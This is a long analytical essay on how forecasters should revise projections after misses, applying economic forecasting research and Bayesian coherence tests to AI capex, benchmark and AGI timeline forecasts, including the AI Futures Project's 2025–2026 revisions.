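If the growth rate is fixed, a forecaster who learns from past misses should make smaller ones over time, on average. The misses on AI capex grew instead, so slow learning about a fixed rate explains them poorly, and growth probably sped up.

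AI forecasters also face questions closer to the interest-rate problem. After a jump like the arrival of reasoning models, they have to judge from only a few years of data whether the gain is a one-off or the start of faster growth. Farmer and colleagues add that occasional breaks in the process would prolong learning further, potentially for centuries.

When Farmer and colleagues gave the simulated interest-rate forecasters very spread-out starting beliefs, the forecasters' typical errors shrank slightly at short horizons, grew slightly at long ones and stayed virtually the same overall. A long run of errors in the same direction therefore does not prove that a better forecast was available at the time. These forecasters also could not have improved by adding their average past error to each new forecast, because they had already used every past error to update their beliefs.

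### Noise, overreaction and the cost of revising

Other economists attribute the same errors to unreliable information. If each new reading is unreliable, a sensible forecaster moves only part of the way towards it, so the average forecast lags behind events. A forecaster who closes three-quarters of the gap leaves an error a third as large as the revision. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found pervasive evidence of such lags among professional forecasters and others, in the United States and abroad.

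Farmer and colleagues object that professional forecasters follow the news daily and can observe interest rates exactly. This objection is weaker for AI, because developers of closed models often don't disclose their training compute, and the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twelve times the lower end.

Noise has trouble explaining long runs of misses in the same direction. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) found in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* that average forecast errors after an economic shock halve in roughly six months to a year. At that speed, between 1/16 and 1/256 of the error remains after four years. Noise could produce four years of such misses only if new shocks kept arriving in the same direction.

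Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found that individual forecasters often react too much to news even though the average forecast reacts too little. Their model combines noisy information with a tendency to overweight outcomes that recent news makes more likely. Suppose a quantity rises by 1, and each forecaster sees a separate noisy reading of the rise. Given the noise, each should move their forecast 40% of the way towards their reading, but they move it 60%. Each forecaster overreacts, but the noise cancels out in the average forecast, which rises by 0.6 and is still 0.4 too low.

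Forecasters may also be reluctant to revise. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) shows that professional forecasters change their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts. In its model, forecasters face a fixed penalty for each revision and care about the consensus, so a published forecast can lag behind what the forecaster believes.

These explanations make different predictions, which forecasters can check if they have repeated forecasts from the same people.

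| Explanation | Individual forecasters | How long errors last |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Much like the average forecast | Years or decades |
| Noisy information | Own revisions don't predict own errors | Until more readings arrive |
| Noise with overreaction | Revise too much, although the average revises too little | Until more readings arrive |
| Costly revisions | No change for a while, then a jump | Until the next revision |

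The Treasury bill forecasts fit a mixture of explanations. When the average forecast for three quarters ahead rose by 1 point, the outcome tended to be 0.62 points higher than the new forecast. For individual forecasters, the figure was 0.29. Noise alone predicts zero for individuals and overreaction predicts a negative number, so neither can explain this result by itself. Slow learning alone doesn't explain why the figure for individuals is about half that for the average. However, the bias was almost identical for individuals and the average, which fits slow learning well.

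Nobody can yet run this comparison properly for AI, because it needs both outcomes to check forecasts against and many individuals who repeatedly forecast the same quantity.

### When old misses stop counting

All these explanations treat a forecaster's errors as one continuous pattern. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports research that found systematic errors vary over time, and attributes this to unforeseeable structural changes. If the pattern of errors changes, an average over the whole record may not describe any period well, especially the present.

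Prieto made a similar argument about AI after analysing the Metaculus tournament. A Metaculus employee asked how likely forecasters were to underestimate benchmark progress again on a new set of questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that they had underestimated it so far, but replied that they wouldn't necessarily keep doing so. Forecasters might have learned to expect faster progress, or progress might slow down. Prieto wouldn't have bet on a slowdown but thought forecasters had already learned something, and reported having done so too.

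Prieto also doubted that the errors on computing power would recur. The largest came from a spike in the price of graphics chips. Prieto thought supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners could probably explain the spike. Both were temporary, so the error gives little reason to expect a similar one in the next forecast, even if nobody has learned anything from it.

The argument is a sound warning, but it needs evidence that forecasters changed something. Benchmark forecasts did improve. By 2025, the errors in the AI Digest survey were mostly modest and went in both directions, although the forecasters were different people. But capex analysts forecast the same growth for 2025 as they had for 2024, so their earlier miss was still relevant.

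A forecaster can check for a correction as follows:

1. Record the date of each forecast, the method behind it and the latest data its author had.
2. Mark every change of method, such as a new growth rate or a switch to a different benchmark.
3. Score the current method only on forecasts made after the latest change.
4. If none of those has resolved, run the current method on earlier years, or assume that only part of the old bias remains.

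Forecasts in a single survey can start from different figures, and an error caused by an outdated figure is a poor guide to forecasts that start from current data. According to Epoch AI, some AI Digest respondents who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified seemed to start from a best score of 55%, though OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%. The organisers had updated the figure several weeks after the survey opened.

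Suppose an observer accepts Prieto's 80% chance that the old bias was real and thinks there is a 50% chance that forecasters have since removed it. The chance that today's forecast still has the bias is then 40%, so the observer should raise today's forecast by at most 40% of the old average miss.

Adding the full average of past misses to a growth rate that has already been updated risks correcting for the same misses twice, and the resulting error grows with the forecast horizon. In the worked series, adding the old average miss of 0.325 to the updated growth rate of 1.21 raises the forecast for year 8 from 10.1 doublings to 11.4, which makes it about 2.5 times as large in ordinary units.

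A stubborn forecaster could exploit this procedure by changing method every year, never building up a record and always claiming that the latest fault is fixed. The remedy is to score the first forecasts made after each change as a separate series. If they keep missing in the same direction, the forecaster's corrections are too small. Hypermind's forecasters, for example, were too low on MMLU in 2022 and again in 2023, after they had seen the first result. A single repeat like this is weak evidence of undercorrection, and it would take three or four to make a strong case.

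### AI forecasters who changed their minds

In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

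| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered both times, so the change is a real revision. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which charts named individuals' forecasts, also argues for following the same people over time, since an average can move just because different people are answering.

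Superforecasters, who had given lower probabilities than experts to rapid AI progress in the 2022 tournament, later revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, closing half the gap between the two groups. But about 74% of panellists stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Of the rest, who moved by more than a point, 15% of the panel raised their answer and 11% lowered it.

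Nobody can score these answers until 2040. The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates don't show how far panellists had moved on AGI, because the impact question was the first that the institute had repeated from its 2025 survey.

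The survey's near-term forecast is a better test of whether the experts had corrected enough. The median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by year-end, which implied one doubling every 216 days, close to the old seven-month rate. If it had instead doubled about every 130 days, the faster pace METR had already reported for its 50% horizon, it would have reached almost 6 hours by year-end.

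Panellists had come to see AI as more important in the long run, but their near-term forecast still implied roughly the old trend. Anthropic's Mythos preview almost reached the experts' median forecast before the survey closed. This is only one question, and one model's score is noisy, but it counts against the claim that forecasters had already corrected themselves.

The AI Futures Project moved its AGI forecasts later, then earlier again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all changed their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again, which FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, attributes to rapid progress at Anthropic.

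An observer could easily have corrected for the same miss twice. The group's estimate that events in 2025 moved at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* applies to the scenario as published that April. Its authors had already allowed for slower progress when they switched to later dates during the year. An observer who also slowed their end-of-2025 forecasts to 65% would have counted the slow year twice, just as Kokotajlo and Lifland were about to move their dates earlier.

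A forecast can also stay nearly the same while the method behind it changes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the group's forecast dates had become only slightly earlier by August, though its model and evidence had noticeably improved. The original model relied on METR's time horizons, and the new version also used revenue data and estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. Because the method changed, anyone grading the group should start a new record in August 2026.

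### How people respond to signs of change

Laboratory experiments help explain why some forecasters correct too little and others too much. In Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), students watched a computer draw red and blue balls, starting from an urn with mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching permanently to an urn with mostly blue ones. The students were told the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each urn, so Bayes' rule gave a correct answer at every step.

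The correct answer depends heavily on the chance of a switch and the mix of balls in each urn. Suppose the chance of a switch before the first draw is 20%, and one urn is 90% red and the other 90% blue. The odds of a switch start at 1 to 4, and drawing a blue ball is nine times as likely from the blue urn as from the red one, so a first blue ball raises the probability of a switch to 69%. If the chance is 2% and the urns are 60% red and 60% blue, the same ball raises it to only 3%.

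Participants didn't adjust enough for how often changes happened or how strong the evidence was. In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and should have switched to blue once the probability of a change passed 50%. When changes were rare and the balls were weak evidence, they switched at an average probability of 11%. When changes were common and the balls were strong evidence, they waited until 90%. Massey and Wu call this system neglect because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it.

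In another of the experiments, participants learned after each round whether and when the urn had changed, but they improved only a little, early in the session, and the pattern remained. Its cause is less certain. A reviewer of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a later study of a similar task, pointed out that people might simply pull every probability towards the average they had seen in the experiment, which would produce similar results.

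The pattern fits parts of the AI record. Companies report their capex precisely every quarter, and capex growth has changed a lot. The experiments would therefore predict underreaction, and analysts did underreact. A single time-horizon estimate is much noisier, so overreaction is the greater danger there. Unlike the students in the experiments, AI forecasters don't know how often trends change. They can at least write down estimates of how often such trends break and how reliable the new measurement is before deciding how much to change a forecast.

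*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 people who forecast world events in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. It scored them with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. People who made frequent, small updates averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The typical participant made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11.

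Atanasov and colleagues found that small updates were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, which needed little correction. Participants who updated often tended to make better final forecasts. When the researchers recalculated everyone's last forecasts with updates up to 30% smaller, scores got worse by as much as 4%. Making updates 20–30% larger improved scores by about 0.3%. So participants reacted slightly too little on average, and 65% of them would have done better with larger updates.

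People who often re-entered the same forecast were also slightly less accurate. But the study compared different people and didn't test whether one person becomes more accurate after they stop re-entering old forecasts, so it doesn't show that they should have changed their forecasts for the sake of it.

The tournament's questions mostly ran for about three months and concerned politics and economics, where news often arrives gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to fields such as clinical drug trials, where a few announcements contain most of the information. News about AI can also arrive this way. Minerva's MATH result came out in a single day, and even a forecaster who had checked the news every week until then would have needed a very large update.

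## Revisions that can be predicted

Nobody can yet score a forecast about the 2030s, but the forecaster may already have revised it several times, and those revisions are evidence too. If someone has moved the expected arrival of human-level AI earlier five times in a row, it is natural to think they should have moved it further the first time. The argument has three steps:

1. A coherent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, each weighted by how likely it is.
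2. So a forecaster who expects to revise in a known direction should make that revision now.
3. A forecaster whose revisions have all gone one way could have expected them, and so failed to revise in time.

Here a coherent forecaster is one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them by Bayes' rule.

### Why expected revisions should average zero

Step 1 is a short piece of algebra, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, sets out in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If H is the claim and E is evidence that may or may not turn up, then

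P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities that the forecaster might hold after looking for the evidence.

Step 2 is too strong. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They know they will probably revise upwards, but an 80% chance of rising 8 points balances a 20% chance of falling 32 points, so they have no reason to change their estimate now. A forecaster should revise in advance only if the average of the possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, differs from zero.

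Carlsmith worries that people get this average wrong because distant events feel unreal. Someone might guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise their probability to only 20%, and so put it at 18% today. If seeing the model would actually raise it to 50%, it should be 42% today.

Carlsmith made a similar mistake. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. Without needing new evidence, Carlsmith soon realised that anyone facing machines that outperform people at science and strategy would be much more worried than that, and more than doubled the 5%.

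The same algebra limits how far a probability is likely to move. A coherent forecaster can give at most a 1/x chance that their probability will ever reach x times its current value, because otherwise the average of their later probabilities would exceed the current one. Someone at 5% should therefore think it at most 50% likely that they will ever reach 10%.

Step 1 has exceptions. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate now, because they don't trust the later one. The rule also assumes that forecasters have already worked out everything their beliefs imply. Someone who finds a mistake in their model should correct it at once, even if their old probabilities made such a large change very unlikely.

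### Coherent forecasters who keep revising one way

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and the forecaster knows this. The average wait is ten years, so the expected date is year 10. If year 1 passes without the event, the average wait is again ten years, and the expected date moves to year 11. The forecaster knew this would probably happen but had no reason to move the date in advance, because there was also a 10% chance that the event would come in year 1:

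0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10

| Years passed without the event | Expected date | Chance that it happens by the end of year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 10 | 65% |
| 1 | Year 11 | 61% |
| 3 | Year 13 | 52% |
| 5 | Year 15 | 41% |
| 9 | Year 19 | 10% |

The chance of five years without the event is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a coherent forecaster will probably postpone the date five times in a row.

The expected date can even move more than a year later with each year that passes without the event. Suppose the forecaster thinks the yearly chance of the event is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. Those chances imply average waits of 5 and 20 years, so the expected date is year 12.5. A year without the event makes the 5% chance more plausible, and the expected date moves to year 14.1.

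This example shows only that repeatedly moving a date later can be coherent. Time passing without the event pushes the date back, so a forecaster who keeps moving it earlier must be receiving news that outweighs this effect. But repeatedly raising a probability can also be coherent, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out. Suppose the event in the table is a stall in AI progress, and AI will reach some milestone only if it goes ten years without one. The chance of reaching the milestone is 35% at the start, 59% after five years without a stall and 90% after nine.

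Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with another example. A passenger in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger will probably see no sign and raise their estimate of the risk to 10%. This explains why a two-point rise can be likely in advance, but the passenger could have given a jump to 50% at most a 16% chance.

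### Predictable in hindsight or beforehand

The forecasters in these examples expect their next revision to be zero on average. Their records look one-sided because we see them before the surprise that would have balanced them. Suppose 100 people each forecast a different event that has a 10% chance of happening each year. After a year, about 90 of them postpone their expected date by one year and 10 bring it forward by nine, so the average revision is zero. Anyone who looks only at the events that haven't happened will see 90 forecasters who all postponed. Forecasts of AI milestones that nobody has reached are subject to the same selection effect.

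The worked series shows how a one-way record can also come from slow rational learning. The forecaster who started with a slope of 1, give or take 0.2, and updated it every year would have made these forecasts for year 8:

| Forecast made after year | Forecast for year 8, in doublings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 10.1 |

All four revisions were upward, even though the forecaster followed Bayes' rule throughout. Someone who knew that true growth was about 1.3 could have predicted that the forecasts would tend to rise, but the forecaster did not know this. Given the forecaster's beliefs, each revision was equally likely to go up or down regardless of the earlier ones, so the chance of four in the same direction was 1/8.

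Step 3 therefore does not hold in general. To show that a forecaster should have revised sooner, a critic has to identify information the forecaster had at the time that predicted the next revision.

### Economists' successive revisions

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) describes a test that uses only a forecaster's own past revisions, which the forecaster always knows. If a forecaster uses past forecasts efficiently, each revision should be uncorrelated with the one before. A forecaster who receives news that justifies raising a forecast by one percentage point, but raises it by half a point now and a quarter point next time, will fail the test because each increase predicts another.

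Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. The same events probably affected many of the forecasts, so the 51 results are not independent, but such a lopsided count is hard to attribute to chance.

*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions that four major forecasters and their consensus made between 1978 and 1982. It found that the forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed to avoid large, sudden changes. The period included an oil shock and two American recessions, so some of the correlation between revisions could reflect forecasters learning about unfamiliar conditions. Even so, the two studies make it reasonable to suspect slow updating when a professional's forecasts keep moving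 in the same direction.

Noise in reported forecasts can hide slow updating. If a forecaster always believes an event will come in 2030 but once carelessly reports 2031, the record shows a revision of +1 year followed by one of −1. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests the changing beliefs of AI agents, notes that consecutive revisions share one noise term with opposite signs. This lowers the correlation between them, so a noisy forecaster can pass Nordhaus's test while still responding too slowly to real news.

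### How much beliefs move and how much they settle

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that compares the movement in a forecaster's probabilities with the fall in the forecaster's uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

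One of their examples uses two tosses of a fair coin, with a forecaster who gives the probability of two heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so movement averages 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16, and always ends at zero.

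Too much movement suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news or forgets earlier evidence, and too little suggests the opposite. A steady drift produces very little movement. Ten steps of 5 points from 50% to 100% give a movement of 0.025, a tenth of the 0.25 by which uncertainty falls. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that low movement in a single record never rules out coherent updating, so it takes many records to show that someone drifts too smoothly. Their example is a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe before election day. The probability of a win rises a little every day without a gaffe, just as the chance of the AI milestone rose every year without a stall.

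Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second, so the excess was partly a personal habit. Random reporting errors also add movement, but to explain the result they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecaster at 50%, which is implausibly large.

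This can be consistent with Nordhaus's finding that economists revise too slowly, because people can respond too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence, as in Massey and Wu's urn experiments. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports the same pattern in betting and financial markets. A forecaster's record could therefore contain both unnecessary swings and a slow, predictable drift, and the movement test might miss the drift because the swings offset it.

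### The published history of AI timelines

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published more revisions of their AI timelines than most forecasters. Their medians moved to earlier dates in the years before *AI 2027* came out, then reversed direction in 2025 and again in early 2026. The subtitle of *Q1 2026 timelines update* was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

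Press reports made the 2025 revision look larger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared the scenario's date, which the authors considered the single most likely date, with a later median. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely for the scenario's main features.

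A forecast's most likely date and its median date can be far apart. For an event with a 10% chance every year, the most likely year is year 1, the median is year 7 and the average is year 10. Someone who compared a forecaster's most likely year with the same forecaster's median would report a six-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

Nordhaus's test gives little evidence that the real revisions were predictable. If each period of movement in one direction before 2026 counts as one revision, there are four: forecasts moved earlier, then later, then earlier in April 2026 and slightly earlier again in August. Of the three consecutive pairs, two are reversals and one is a continuation. Three pairs can't establish a correlation, and grouping the revisions this way hides any run within a period. Counting Kokotajlo and Lifland separately adds little evidence, because they share a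 model and respond to much of the same news.

Testing medians for predictable revisions can also mislead, because only probabilities and averages have to equal their expected future values. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone will arrive in 2028 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2040, and will learn next year which is right. The median is 2028 today, but next year it will be either 2028 or 2040, with an expected value of almost 2033. The forecaster is coherent even though they expect the median to rise by nearly five years.

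Applying the movement test to a series of dates requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was about them. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be very likely for some coherent forecaster. The test needs probabilities for a fixed date, and the published medians give only a few of these. In April, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of Automated Coder by mid-2028. That probability must have been lower the previous December, when the median was late 2029. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* noted that the new timelines lay between the initial ones and those of late 2025, so the chance given to mid-2028 had probably started above 50%.

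Suppose the forecast fell from 55% to 35% and then rose to 50% (only the last figure is real). The fall raised the chance that the milestone would *not* arrive in time from 45% to 65%, so by the 1/x rule a coherent forecaster could have given the fall a probability of up to 69%. By the same rule, the rise from 35% to 50% had a probability of up to 70%. Both moves together could therefore have had a probability as high as 48%, so they are not evidence of incoherence.

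The two changes give a total movement of 0.0625. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. At this rate, reaching 3 would take 96 revisions, or 24 years of quarterly updates. Pooling many forecasters would be faster if they all published probabilities for fixed dates. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, for example, gave a 60% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

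Lifland's 2022 revision roughly doubled the probability of transformative AI by 2036. A coherent forecaster could have given that rise about a 50% chance beforehand, so it does not show that Lifland should have raised the probability sooner.

Some revisions also come from changes to a model rather than from news about AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. If the project's forecasters changed their minds about it, their dates could move by years without any new measurement. Such a revision can correct an earlier mistake, but it reveals little about how well they respond to evidence.

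In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the revision was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

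Nordhaus's test needs at least two revisions, so it can't be applied to this one alone. The 1/x rule gives a rough idea of how surprising the revision was. If, to take invented figures, Patel's probability for 2030 had risen from 15% to 55%, a coherent forecaster could have given such a rise at most a 27% chance. That is surprising but doesn't prove incoherence, and people who change their minds this much attract more attention.

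Whether Patel should have revised the forecast sooner depends on how likely Patel had thought the advances in mathematics were. If they were a surprise, a large revision was right. If Patel already thought them likely, most of the revision should have come earlier, as with Carlsmith's 5%. A forecast made in the spring would settle the question if it gave both the probability of such advances and the date Patel would expect if they happened.

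## When leaving a projection unchanged is justified

A forecaster who changes nothing after a miss needs a justification as much as one who makes a large revision. In the worked series, the forecaster who updated every year closed between 16% and 31% of the gap each time. Only someone certain of the old growth rate could have closed none of it. A less certain forecaster who changes nothing must think the miss contains almost no information about the future. That can be right, but the reason should be specific enough that a later observation could prove it wrong.

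### Reasons that can be enough

A forecaster can ignore a shock that will fade before the target date. During the spike in graphics-chip prices that upset the Metaculus forecasts, someone forecasting those prices several years ahead could reasonably have kept the old trend, but should have dropped it if prices stayed high after the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom had passed. It helps to state beforehand how fast the gap should close. If half of each deviation fades within a year, the worked series' gap of 0.3 doublings in year 1 should have shrunk to 0.15 in year 2, but it grew to 0.5, then to 0.9 and 1.3. To keep the old trend, the forecaster would have to assume new upward shocks of 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85 doublings, the last almost three standard deviations.

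A miss also needs no further response if the current projection already accounts for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project distrusted the group's first timelines model and added more than a year to its date for a superhuman coder. In August 2026, Lifland added a smaller delay to the newer model's dates because the group had tested that model more thoroughly. This reason fails if forecasts made after the revision keep missing in the same direction, or if nobody made the revision. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Lifland's co-author Brendan Halstead noted that the model's input data dated from the previous December, although Halstead had since come to expect more AI capex. Over those months, the analysts' consensus for 2026 capex had risen from $527 billion to $794 billion.

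Leaving a projection unchanged can be justified when a miss comes from a change in the measure rather than in what it measures. Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so, as Epoch AI records, the question could not be resolved, and it gave forecasters no reason to update. When a new version of a measure replaces an old one, as with METR's tasks, forecasters can score the same models on both. If the miss remains on the old version, the change in the measure did not cause it.

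Forecasters can misuse this reason by rejecting a measure only after it has gone against them. The AI Futures Project's largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which the group had chosen to measure with a survey. It wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. Even if so, the group should keep the miss on the record and name the better measure before the next forecast.

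Other evidence can offset a miss. Growth in the worked series averaged 1.325 doublings a year. A forecaster who also had an independent and equally reliable indicator pointing to 0.675 would be right to keep the projection at 1, the average of the two. This justification fails if both indicators depend on the same data, or if the next few results miss in the same direction. Offsetting evidence is also easy to find for a forecaster who is looking for it, so forecasters should search just as hard after a success.

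A nearby limit can justify keeping a projection that has been too low. In August Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment would reach 1.8% of American GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, and noted that earlier build-outs of general-purpose technologies had peaked at 2% to 5%. If AI investment grew by 87% a year, the rate expected for hyperscalers' capex in 2026, and GDP grew by 5%, it would reach 3.2% of GDP in 2027 and 5.7% in 2028, above the earlier peaks. The limit therefore justifies not extending recent growth to 2028, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping a low forecast for 2027. Goldman Sachs' own strategists thought the 2027 consensus was probably too conservative. Spending could also exceed past peaks. If it passed 5% of GDP while early indicators such as the rental price of AI chips stayed strong, the forecaster would have to give up the argument for a limit. In August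 all the indicators that Goldman Sachs tracks were near the top of their range since 2022.

A miss can also be real and lasting but have little bearing on the target. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts this as evidence about the automation of AI research but not about superintelligence. Many people with long timelines think progress outside AI research will depend on collecting data in other fields, and METR did not study that.

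This argument is a better reason to keep the gap between the two milestones than to keep the later date. If a forecaster expected superhuman AI researchers in 2030 and superintelligence 15 years later, and now expects the researchers in 2028, they should move superintelligence from 2045 to 2043. Keeping 2045 makes sense only if the date depends on how long it takes to collect outside data, regardless of when AI research is automated. Fast gains in fields where data are slow to collect would be evidence against that view.

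### The SWE-bench overshoot

AI Digest respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, about seven points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer suggested the shortfall might even be due to chance and concluded that forecasters as a group should not update much.

Respondents expected the score to rise 16.3 points from 71.7%, but it rose 9.2. Luck on the test itself can't explain the 7.1-point shortfall, because a score of about 81% on 500 problems has a standard error of only 1.8 points. Chance might still explain it in another way, since the best score also depends on which models companies happen to release and test before the deadline.

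Other evidence better supports the reviewer's conclusion. About 87% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome, so most respondents had allowed for it. The benchmark was also close to its practical ceiling. The many models Epoch AI had run on it had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the median forecast required a single model to do better than all of them combined. A shortfall there is stronger evidence about the last few problems on one test than about AI progress. On the survey's other benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were close on two and much too low on two.

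The conclusion therefore holds for forecasts of AI progress in general, but not for the rule of thumb behind the forecast, that scores climb quickly until they are almost at the maximum. The AI Futures Project's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too high. Some survey respondents started from an outdated score of 55%, so those who started from the correct score probably overshot by more than the median forecast did. Someone applying the same rule to another benchmark that starts around 70% should lower the forecast a little, and by more if scores on several such benchmarks slow down before nearing the maximum.

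The reviewer added that individual forecasters might still need to update. A group's median can be about right while many of its members are far off in both directions.

### The AI Futures Project's August forecast

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had barely changed. Its two new methods for estimating when Automated Coder will arrive, one based on coding speed-ups and the other on revenue, gave dates close to those based on METR's time horizon. The April medians below come from *Q1 2026 timelines update* and the August figures from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

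| Forecaster | April median | August median | August 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

"Barely changed" describes Lifland's forecast better than Kokotajlo's. In mid-August, Kokotajlo's old median was about 22 months away and his new one about 15, so the expected wait had shrunk by about a third. The group had also clarified that it was forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible, which some of the authors had not assumed before, and this could partly explain why a forecast changed or stayed the same.

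The authors treated the agreement between the three methods as a reason for slightly more confidence. But all three use the same model to convert growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) into a date, so an error in the growth estimate would affect all three dates. The authors also chose the parameters, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views may have subconsciously biased those choices. Suppose each method has a typical error of 18 months. Averaging the three would reduce that to about 10 months if their errors were independent, but only to about 15 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

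Less than three months later, the group reversed its position. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, which was the most aggressive. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on AI able to replace a company's human researchers arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

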